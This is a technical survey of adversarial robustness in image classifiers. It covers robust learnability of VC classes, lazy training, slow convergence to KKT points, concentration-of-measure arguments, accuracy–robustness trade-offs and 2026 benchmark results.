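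The same procedure fails on the task with hidden directions. The average squared distance between two examples is the same there whether or not they share a class, so it gives no basis for grouping them by class.

This suggests a way to tell optimiser bias from hardness. Optimiser bias is the likely cause if simple statistics, such as distances between examples, reveal the robust structure and a different algorithm, activation function or loss recovers it. Hardness is the likely cause if the robust rule depends on something that efficient algorithms cannot extract from the data, while a fragile shortcut predicts the label. On such a task, even adversarial training would not make a network robust on new examples, although a large enough network could still be robust at every training example. Fragility at the training examples therefore points to the training method or the size of the network.

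Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse that makes it less plausible that image classification is such a task. Suppose an efficient robust classifier exists, but an efficient attack defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Applying the attack to examples from each class produces two distributions that are far apart, because the robust classifier separates them, yet no efficient algorithm that learns from samples can tell them apart. Cryptographers know how to build one-way functions from any such pair. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if photographs of everyday objects could be used to build cryptography, and they take this as a reason for optimism about natural tasks.

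That is an unproven intuition. The converse also requires a single attack that works against every learned classifier, so it does not cover tasks that are hard in a weaker sense. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn wrote that the most important open question for their thesis is whether hardness holds for natural distributions, and the later constructions that use codes and secret keys do not answer it.

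### When the robust classifier lies outside the class

A different obstacle remains even with unlimited computing time. In ordinary learning, choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors works given enough examples, provided the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way). Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that the robust version of this rule can fail even when the VC dimension is 1.

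To see why, take 300 points with the label $+1$, far enough apart that the balls of allowed perturbations around them do not overlap. Each classifier in the class outputs $-1$ at one point in each of exactly 100 balls and $+1$ everywhere else. There is one classifier for each choice of 100 balls, and no two classifiers output $-1$ at the same point. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require two classifiers that both output $-1$ at the same point.

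Suppose the data comes from only 200 of the points, and the learner has seen 100 of them. One classifier in the class has no faults in any of the 200 relevant balls, but the learner cannot identify it because many classifiers have zero robust training error. Each of these has its 100 faults among the 200 unseen points. Half of those points belong to the data, so on average 50 of the faults fall on the data, for a robust error of 25%. The same problem occurs with larger training sets in larger versions of the example, and Montasser and colleagues combined these versions into a single class of VC dimension 1 for which no number of examples is enough.

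This argument applies to *proper* learners, which must output a member of the class. An *improper* learner may output something else, such as a majority vote among several members. In this example, a vote among any three different classifiers is correct everywhere, because no two of them are wrong at the same point. Montasser and colleagues proved that a more elaborate vote works for every class of finite VC dimension and every kind of perturbation, but their bound on the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension.

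*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently lowered the bound to that of ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Both methods minimise the robust training error on many random subsamples and combine the resulting classifiers by voting.

In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each subsample keeps every example with probability $1/2$. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust on the data, then a classifier trained on a subsample containing $x_i$ is correct at every perturbation of $x_i$. If it makes robust mistakes on $r$ particular examples, its subsample must have missed all of them, which has probability $2^{-r}$. The VC dimension $V$ limits the number of possible patterns of mistakes, so patterns with many mistakes must be rare. Hanneke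 and Shaeiri proved that when each of the $n$ training examples is left out in turn and used to test the vote of classifiers trained on subsamples of the rest, at most $60V$ of these tests fail. With $V=10$ and 60,000 examples, that is at most 1%.

This is consistent with the finding that robust learning can require about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning in the two-cluster model, because the new bounds are for the worst possible data distribution. Linear classifiers have a VC dimension of about $d$, so in the worst case ordinary and robust learning both need a number of examples proportional to $d$. The two-cluster data is unusually easy for ordinary learning, but less so for robust learning.

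Whether a neural network belongs to the class depends partly on its size, since a vote among several networks is itself a larger network. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that this resembles the law of robustness, but they don't claim a formal link. They also ask whether voting among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

### The computation that remains

Montasser also showed that the number of times a learner must minimise the robust training error is of the order of the *dual VC dimension*. This is the largest number of classifiers whose predictions can take every possible combination as the input varies. It is about as large as $V$ for linear classifiers, but for some classes it reaches $2^{V+1}-1$, or 2,047 for $V=10$. Montasser proved that, for some such classes, a learner that relies on these minimisations cannot manage with fewer, however many examples it has, whereas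 three minimisations are enough in ordinary learning.

Robust learning is therefore efficient whenever the minimisation is efficient and the dual VC dimension is moderate. For neural networks, the minimisation is the hard part, and adversarial training only approximates it. Even checking whether a trained network is robust can be hard. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that deciding whether some allowed perturbation changes a ReLU network's label is NP-complete, so an algorithm that always did this efficiently would also efficiently solve many problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. This is a worst-case result about arbitrary networks, and some networks are easier to check. For example, a few lines of algebra prove that the network with one neuron per example is robust.

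For one classical problem, requiring robustness adds almost nothing to the computing time. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) studies how to match the accuracy of the best linear classifier when the labels are noisy and the inputs follow a log-concave distribution with light tails. A linear classifier is fairly robust here. With Gaussian inputs and a boundary through the origin, only about 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary. But the best earlier algorithm outputs the sign of a polynomial, which can be far less robust. If the polynomial is the product of 100 coordinates, more than 99.9% of inputs lie within 0.1 of a point with a different label.

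Lange and Vasilyan restrict the fit to polynomials whose output rarely changes under random noise, then correct the label at points where random perturbations often flip it. The resulting classifier's error exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most order $\varepsilon$, and the share of inputs within $r$ of a differently labelled point is at most of order $r+\varepsilon$. The algorithm runs in time $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, the same as the earlier algorithm without the robustness guarantee. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the exponent is about 100, so neither algorithm is practical.

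## Whether theorems about the limit of training describe training as it is run

Computational hardness cannot explain why training fails on nearly orthogonal examples or well-separated clusters, so the bias of gradient descent is the leading explanation. Most of the evidence for that bias comes from theorems about KKT points, which describe a network after infinitely long training. Real training starts from random weights and stops after a finite number of steps, so the theorems matter in practice only if networks get close to the limit by then.

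### Random weights

A network is usually fragile before training starts. Take a two-layer ReLU network with $m$ hidden neurons and no biases,

$$\Phi(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and every hidden weight comes from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$. At a fixed input of length $\sqrt d$, each neuron's sum has a standard normal distribution. About half the neurons are active, and the output has a typical size of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$.

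The gradient with respect to the input is $\frac1{\sqrt m}$ times the sum of $a_jw_j$ over the active neurons. Each $w_j$ has length about 1 and the signs are random, so the squared lengths add up and the gradient has length about 0.71, the same as the size of a typical output. If the slope stays constant, a step of length $0.71/0.71=1$ against the gradient brings a typical output to zero. In 10,000 dimensions the input has length 100, so this step changes it by 1%. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes the output by only 0.007.

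The slope stays nearly constant because a step of length 1 turns an input of length 100 by about 0.01 radians, and a random neuron switches on or off within that angle with probability $0.01/\pi$, or 0.3%. The random network therefore behaves much like a random linear classifier near the input. In any dimension $d$, a random hyperplane through the origin typically passes within a distance of about 1 from a given input of length $\sqrt d$.

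*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first proof of this kind, showing that following the gradient over a short distance flips the label in networks where every layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step is enough in a two-layer ReLU network whose width lies between slightly more than $d$ and about $e^{d^{0.24}}$. The paper also noted that a step along $\sum_ja_jw_j$ works just as well. That direction does not depend on the input, so random networks have universal perturbations too.

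Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, later extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on the width and allowed almost any activation function. But Bartlett and colleagues also showed that if the number of layers grows polynomially with $d$, a random network computes a nearly constant function and has no adversarial perturbations. Montanari and Wu point out that thresholds can also protect a network. With the activation $\max\{0,t-1\}$ and inputs much shorter than $\sqrt d$, no neuron comes near its threshold, so a small perturbation does not change the output. Network A's negative biases protect it in a similar way.

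These theorems fix the input and then draw the weights independently of it. Training removes that independence. It raises the scores of the training examples, and the robust radius depends on the ratio of score to slope. If training raised a score from 0.71 to 35 and left the slope unchanged, the distance to the boundary would grow from 1 to about 50. Vardi and colleagues gave this difference between random and trained networks as a reason for studying KKT points, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

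In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, after scaling every image to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, a perturbation a few units long was enough to change the classification. That is close to the prediction for random networks, but trained networks could be vulnerable to perturbations of this size for other reasons, such as feature averaging.

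### When the weights barely move

The random-network argument still applies when training changes the weights very little. In the scaling used above, a network is in the *lazy regime* if no hidden weight vector has moved more than $C/\sqrt{md}$ from its start, where $C$ is a constant. With 100,000 neurons, 784 dimensions and $C=10$, each weight vector has length about 1 and moves by at most 0.0011.

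Such tiny movements can still fit the labels. Each one changes a neuron's sum by at most $C/\sqrt m$, and adding this up over $m$ neurons with the factor $1/\sqrt m$ changes the output by up to $C$, which is enough to correct a starting output of only about 0.71. But the slope stays near 0.71, because the movements alone add at most $C/\sqrt d$ to it, and only neurons whose sums started within $C/\sqrt m$ of zero, about 2.5% of all neurons in this example, can switch on or off. Since the output also stays bounded, the distance to the boundary does not grow with $d$.

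*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every network in the lazy regime at once. The result therefore holds for any loss and any algorithm, including adversarial training, as long as training stays in this regime. For any distribution of inputs on the sphere, an attacker using a perturbation of order 1, up to logarithmic factors, succeeds on at least 90% of inputs.

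The theorem requires a width of at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$. Ignoring constants, both conditions can hold only when $d$ exceeds about three million, so the experiments are more informative about networks of ordinary size. Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with images shrunk to between 25 and 784 pixels. Every network stayed in the lazy regime and misclassified less than 1% of test images. The shortest successful perturbation, relative to the image's length, fell roughly like $1/\sqrt d$, as the theorem predicts.

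They then used adversarial training and pulled the weights back into the allowed region after each step. With 1,000 neurons and $C=10$, robust accuracy dropped to zero once perturbations were slightly longer than 5. Robustness returned when the weights could move further, and once $C$ exceeded about 25, the networks resisted every attack of length 5.6. For 1,000 neurons, $C=25$ lets a weight vector move by about 3% of its length. This shows that the lazy regime is narrow, but a radius of 5.6 is still far below the scale of $\sqrt d=28$.

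The earlier convergence theorems for adversarial training also concern wide networks near their starting weights. Gao and colleagues assume that a robust network exists near those weights, but Wang and colleagues suggest that it may not. The results need not conflict, because Wang's theorem keeps $C$ fixed and excludes exponentially wide networks, whereas Gao's general existence proof can need exponential width. With a slope near 0.71, a radius of order $\sqrt d$ requires a score of order $\sqrt d$, so $C$ would have to grow with the dimension.

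A network that learns less can also be less sensitive to its input. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compared several kinds of training on a regression task with Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and a quadratic target function. They measured sensitivity as the network's average squared slope divided by the target's. For a fully trained network with quadratic activations, the relative test error and the relative sensitivity sum to 1. If the target depends equally on all $d$ directions, a network with $d/2$ neurons has an error of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.5. With $d$ neurons, the error is 0 and the sensitivity is 1. The same trade-off appears in very wide networks that train only their output weights, although their error depends on how well the random hidden weights match the target. Low sensitivity here is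 mostly a sign of poor learning, since a network that always outputs zero has a sensitivity of 0.

Dohmatob and Bietti also state that in lazy training the starting network adds its own sensitivity to that of the trained network without changing the test error, and their simulations show this effect. But the added sensitivity cannot persist where the test error reaches zero, as it does in their theory once there are at least $d$ neurons. Two quadratic functions that agree on Gaussian inputs have the same average slope, so none of the starting network's sensitivity can remain. Weights left over from the starting network are a more serious problem when the data does not vary in every direction, the case that Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi analysed.

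Noisy labels add another source of sensitivity. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) considers a network of random neurons whose width is proportional to $d$ and whose output weights alone are trained. It proves that if such a network memorises even a fraction of $n$ noisy examples, its root-mean-square slope is at least of order $\sqrt n$. For the linearised version of a network with $m$ trained neurons, the bound falls to order $\sqrt{n/m}$. This second bound has the same form as the law of robustness, but it applies to the root-mean-square slope rather than the steepest one.

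### Late in training: two neurons and two points

Smorodinsky and colleagues determined how fast the network in their two-point example approaches the KKT point after it fits its training data. The example uses the network $\Phi(x)=\sigma(w_1x+b_1)-\sigma(w_2x+b_2)$ and the exponential loss. Gradient descent with a fixed step size approaches the same limit as gradient flow, with the boundary at 0. But for almost every starting point with average loss below 0.5, the distance between the boundary and 0 shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps.

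The rate follows from a short calculation. Eventually the first neuron is active only at $x=1$ and the second only at $x=-1$. The two scores are then $s_1=w_1+b_1$ and $s_2=b_2-w_2$. With step size $\eta$, one step changes the weights by

$$w_1,\,b_1:\ +\tfrac\eta2e^{-s_1},\qquad w_2:\ -\tfrac\eta2e^{-s_2},\qquad b_2:\ +\tfrac\eta2e^{-s_2}.$$

Since $w_1$ and $b_1$ always change by the same amount, $p=w_1-b_1$ stays fixed. So does $q=w_2+b_2$. The boundary is the point where the two neurons cancel, and we can write it in terms of these constants and the scores:

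$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}=\frac{p+q+s_2-s_1}{p-q+s_1+s_2}.$$

Each step raises a score $s$ by $\eta e^{-s}$, so the lower score grows faster and the difference $s_2-s_1$ tends to zero. The bias difference $b_2-b_1$ therefore tends to the constant $(p+q)/2$. Meanwhile $e^s$ grows by about $\eta$ per step, so each score is close to $\ln(\eta t)$, and the weight difference $w_1-w_2$ grows at the same rate. The result is

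$$x^*\approx\frac{(p+q)/2}{\ln(\eta t)+(p-q)/2}.$$

Training never removes the imbalance $p+q$ left by the starting weights. It can only make everything else larger, and under the exponential loss that growth is logarithmic in training time. The boundary converges faster only if $p+q$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero when the starting weights are random.

Suppose training starts with $w_1=2.5$, $w_2=-0.5$ and no biases, and uses a step size of 0.05. Then $p=2.5$ and $q=-0.5$, so the bias difference tends to 1. The formulas give the following path:

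| Steps | Boundary $x^*$ | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 trillion | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| $10^{44}$ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The network starts with the best boundary because its biases are zero. Early training pushes the boundary away, since the second neuron has the lower score and its bias grows faster. Getting back to within 0.01 of the best radius requires a weight difference of 100, and hence about $10^{44}$ steps. At its worst, the network still keeps 83% of the best possible radius.

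Smorodinsky and colleagues also proved a bound for finite training times when training starts with zero biases, $w_1$ between 2.7 and 3, and $w_2$ between $-0.5$ and 0. After the first $7/\eta$ steps, the boundary at step $t$ is at least $1/(25+5\ln(1+4\eta t))$ away from 0. With $\eta=0.05$, this guarantees a gap of only about 0.012 at a million steps. He initialisation, a standard method that here draws weights with variance 2, puts both weights in these ranges about 0.15% of the time.

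Their experiment covers typical starts better. They ran gradient descent 10,000 times from He initialisation with step size 0.05, and 2,368 runs reached a small training loss. The others failed because at least one of the two weights started with the wrong sign, which a network this small cannot correct. In more than 10% of the successful runs, the bias difference approached a limit of at least 1 in size, so those runs would need about $10^{43}$ steps or more to reduce the gap to 0.01. The median bias difference is about 0.38, which still implies around $10^{17}$ steps.

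### Faster routes to the limit

Training is slow because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. *Normalised gradient descent* compensates by dividing each gradient by the current loss. In linear models, its error in the margin falls like $1/t$, compared with $1/\ln t$ for ordinary gradient descent. In the two-point example, once each neuron responds only to its own point, the weight difference grows by exactly $\eta$ per step. It rises from 3 to 100 in 1,940 steps, instead of the $10^{44}$ that ordinary gradient descent needs.

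*Progressive rescaling* multiplies the weights by growing factors during training instead of relying on gradient descent to increase their size. In linear models, the error then falls exponentially in $t$. But the two-point example shows why this result may not hold for other models. Multiplying all four parameters by the same number scales the bias difference and the weight difference equally, so the boundary does not move. The imbalance $p+q$ also grows, and later gradient steps do not reduce it.

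Smorodinsky and colleagues also point out that nobody has shown that the accelerated methods keep the implicit bias of gradient descent in nonlinear networks, and that very large steps can overshoot in these networks. A single such step can push a ReLU neuron below its threshold on every training example. Its gradient is then zero, so it stays inactive.

Weight decay, which many practitioners already use, also avoids the problem, because it shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, including the leftovers $p$ and $q$. In the two-point example with a decay strength of 0.0005 and a step size of 0.05, the scores level off near 5.8 and the gap falls to 0.01 after about 110,000 steps. The $1/\ln t$ theorem applies to plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, and a standard addition to training can change the rate substantially.

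### How close to the limit training has to get

Slow convergence weakens predictions of both eventual robustness and eventual fragility. If a network needs $10^{44}$ steps to reach its limit, a robust limit does not guarantee that the deployed network is robust. For the same reason, the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their co-authors do not prove that a network is fragile when ordinary training stops.

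However, the two kinds of prediction need different levels of accuracy. With 2,000 perpendicular examples in 10,000 dimensions, the KKT point found earlier has a robust radius of 2.24, while a network with one neuron per example reaches 50. A trained network with three times the KKT point's radius would still be fragile. Predicting fragility therefore depends on how long training takes to get roughly near the limit, while the $1/\ln t$ result mainly concerns the last few percent of convergence. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be no faster but prove nothing about them.

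Experiments on nearly orthogonal data close part of the gap between the theorems and training as it is run. But the training conditions were unusual, because Vardi and colleagues used a rising learning rate, which speeds up convergence. Their experiments show that networks near the limit are fragile in the predicted direction, but not when the fragility appears or whether a network is also fragile if training stops at a loss of 0.01.

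Weight decay does not clearly favour robustness either. At a stationary point of the penalised loss, the weights are a non-negative combination of the directions that raise the training scores, as they are at a KKT point. Weight decay may therefore bring training closer to the fragile limits as well as the robust ones.

Finite-time theorems avoid the objection. Li and colleagues note that convergence to a KKT point can be logarithmically slow, and their proof of feature averaging does not rely on that convergence. Min and Vidal's proof that a pReLU network becomes robust also applies after a finite time, but it covers only gradient flow from carefully arranged starting weights. So for perpendicular clusters, theory predicts a fragile ReLU network and a robust pReLU network after finite training. For nearly orthogonal examples without clusters, no comparable finite-time theorem yet shows when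 a standard ReLU network becomes fragile.

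## Whether robust classifiers exist for real images, and what explains fragility there

A robust classifier provably exists for artificial clusters, but one may not exist for photographs. If no accurate classifier of photographs is robust, there is none for training to find, and optimiser bias explains fragility only on artificial data.

Human vision is the usual evidence that a robust classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that people supply the correct labels and don't change them when an image changes slightly. Several theorems from 2018 nevertheless seemed to show that fragility is unavoidable in high dimensions.

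### The argument from volume

Treat an image with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in a cube. If a set fills at least half of the cube, nearly every other point lies close to it. The share of the volume farther than $\varepsilon$ from the set is at most

$$1-\Psi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon),$$

where $\Psi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $\varepsilon=1$ this is 0.6%, however many dimensions the cube has. Mathematicians call the effect *concentration of measure*. For comparison, two random points in a cube with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are about 22.6 apart.

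*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applies this to classifiers. Every classifier assigns at least one class no more than half of the cube, so points with other labels fill at least half. With probability at least $1 - U\,(1-\Psi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon))$, a random image from that class is either misclassified or within $\varepsilon$ of a point with another label. Here $U$ is the highest density of the class's images, relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that if $U$ stays bounded as the dimension grows, the average squared change per pixel that an attacker needs tends to zero.

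But $U$ is enormous for images that resemble photographs. Even if the only restriction on a class were that every pixel fell in the lower half of its range, $U$ would be $2^{3072}$. The bound would then guarantee nothing for $\varepsilon$ below about 26, which is more than the distance between two random images.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the assumption about density with one about how images arise. It assumes that a smooth generator turns a vector $z$ of independent standard normal numbers into an image, and that a change of length $s$ in $z$ changes the image by at most $Ls$. For any classifier that divides the vectors into two equally likely classes, at least 95% of vectors lie within 2 of the other class, so at least 95% of images have a differently labelled image within $2L$. This is a serious limit only if $L$ is small. A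 generator that passes smoothly from cats to trucks also produces images halfway between them, which people would find ambiguous too. To avoid producing such images, a generator must change abruptly from cats to trucks, which makes $L$ large and the bound weak.

The same geometry shows what a robust classifier requires. Take inputs of length at most 1, and let $S$ be the set of inputs to which a classifier gives a certain label with a robust radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Every point within $\varepsilon$ of $S$ must also get that label and lie inside the ball of radius 1. By the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, $S$ can then fill at most a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)^d$ of the ball. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=3{,}072$, that is less than one part in $10^{140}$. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) uses this argument to prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one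 class concentrates nearly all its probability in a tiny volume. Conversely, it proves that such concentration makes a robust classifier possible if the small sets for different classes are far enough apart.

Photographs probably meet the first requirement, since random pixels almost never look like anything. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates from samples how robust any classifier with a given error rate could be, and finds that concentration does not explain the fragility of leading classifiers on image benchmarks.

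Concentration matters more directly once a classifier makes mistakes in random noise. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel of an image, and the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, then at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Psi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\Psi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\mu=1\%$, that distance is 0.23, although the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. To raise the distance to 1, the error rate in noise would have to fall to about $10^{-23}$. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares this kind of prediction with trained networks. In two of its examples, the nearest errors were at distances of 0.159 and 0.189, while a flat boundary with the same error rate in noise would be at 0.081 and 0.246, respectively.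 An ordinary error rate in noise may therefore be enough to explain a network's small adversarial perturbations, without a strangely shaped boundary.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

A robust classifier may also exist but be less accurate than a fragile one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this happens in a simple setting. Here is a version with numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of coordinates:

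- One strong coordinate equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each of 10,000 weak coordinates is normally distributed with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1.

A single weak coordinate has the right sign only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore use the average. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak coordinate from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

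No classifier can avoid this trade-off. After the attack, the weak coordinates of a positive example have exactly the same distribution as those of an unperturbed negative example. To resist the attack, a classifier must follow the strong coordinate when the weak ones indicate the other class. But in unperturbed data, the strong coordinate is usually wrong when this happens. If the error on unperturbed data is $\delta$, the accuracy under attack is at most $\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta=19\delta$. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unperturbed data therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) stresses that the trade-off remains even with infinitely many examples and an optimal classifier.

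In this example a fairly accurate robust classifier exists, and only the last five percentage points of accuracy are in question. Photographs are like this only if an attack cannot make the remaining evidence for one class look like evidence for another.

### How far apart differently labelled images are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images with different labels in datasets including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. They used the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

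| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The SVHN figures exclude three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images.

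Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Then a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest possible image is robust to any perturbation smaller than $r$. Such a perturbation leaves a cat image less than $r$ from where it started and more than $r$ from every image of another class, so its label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on such data. They blame the conflict seen in practice on current training methods, which in their experiments left large gaps between training and test accuracy. They also cite work that used optimal transport to compute a lower bound on any classifier's robust error on standard datasets. The bound was zero at the usual radii.

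However, this classifier needs the set of all possible images of each class, and the measurements cover only a finite sample. In high dimensions, a finite sample can be well separated even if its labels are meaningless. Among 50,000 images of random noise the size of CIFAR-10 images, every two almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in some pixel, which is over four times the smallest gap in CIFAR-10. If coin flips decided their labels, a classifier could still be perfectly robust on this sample, but no rule could predict the label of a new image better than chance. If we replace the full set of images in each class with the training images, the classifier becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which mislabels most CIFAR-10 test images when it compares raw pixels.

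Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish what happens in the full distribution. They expect the rare close pairs to matter little, since none appear in the test sets. The absence of such pairs supports the existence of a robust classifier for those test sets, but a training algorithm also has to find that classifier from its training examples.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

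RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how close training has come to producing robust image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, a network from standard training classifies 94.78% of unperturbed images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The adversarially trained network of Madry and his co-authors reached 44.04% under attack. The best result on the leaderboard, as archived in April 2026, was 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) reports a slightly better result for a vision transformer that is not on that list. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best robust accuracy of 62.12%.

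| Dataset | Limit on the perturbation | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy without attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 74.97% | 95.76% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | length 0.5 | 86.06% | 97.00% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 44.07% | 82.45% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.12% | 78.80% | Bunzel |

The ImageNet figure may be too high. It comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack designed for this kind of suppression lowered its score to 73.10%, below that of the original network.

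In practice, robust networks still tend to be less accurate on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with standard networks of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 3.5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of length 0.5, 8.5 points for ImageNet and 17.5 points for CIFAR-100. But the dataset alone does not determine this gap. Wu and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 transformer, trained with the help of 50 million generated images, is more accurate on unperturbed images than the standard network on the leaderboard.

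### What more data and computation buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger networks and datasets could raise the CIFAR-10 result. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images from generative models of varying quality. For perfectly realistic generated images, their fitted formula for the loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

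where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. With good images, the best use of extra computation is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. Following this rule, a network with 79 million parameters beat the earlier record of a network with 267 million, using the same amount of training computation.

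The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024. The record network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, roughly a billionth as many.

Such an extrapolation applies only to the training method and network family used in the fit. Wu and colleagues trained transformers instead and found that larger networks and longer training both helped. A base-sized transformer reached 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000, while a larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000 and 74.97% after 10,000. Adding generated training images helped far more. The base-sized transformer had 56.9% robust accuracy (under a weaker attack than AutoAttack) when trained only on the original images, and 73.8% when nine tenths of its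 training images were generated. This fits the theory that robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning, and the finding that adversarial training overfits small datasets.

On ImageNet, larger networks also tend to be more robust, but there is less evidence on how robustness scales under strong attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that the attack success rate falls with the logarithm of model size, but the attacks were masks, noise and image corruptions, which are much weaker than optimised perturbations.

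### When the attack changes the picture

The limit near 90% seems to reflect the attacked images more than a failure of the networks, because people mislabel many of these images too. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three people from the research team labelled them and were right on about 64% on average, about 25 percentage points less than on the unperturbed versions. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

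Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had left no recognisable object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human figures come from only three researchers, and they don't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them, because the perturbations targeted the network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes another case of people being misled, in which a lecture audience chose the attacker's label for two images changed by at most 8/255 per pixel.

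These images also reveal a weakness in the argument from separation. The closest differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 are 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the attack radius of 0.031. Yet a change within that radius can sometimes make people see a different class, because images that lie between classes are possible even though the dataset doesn't contain them. The distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues would keep the original label for such a changed image, which the benchmark would count as correct even though a person would call it wrong.

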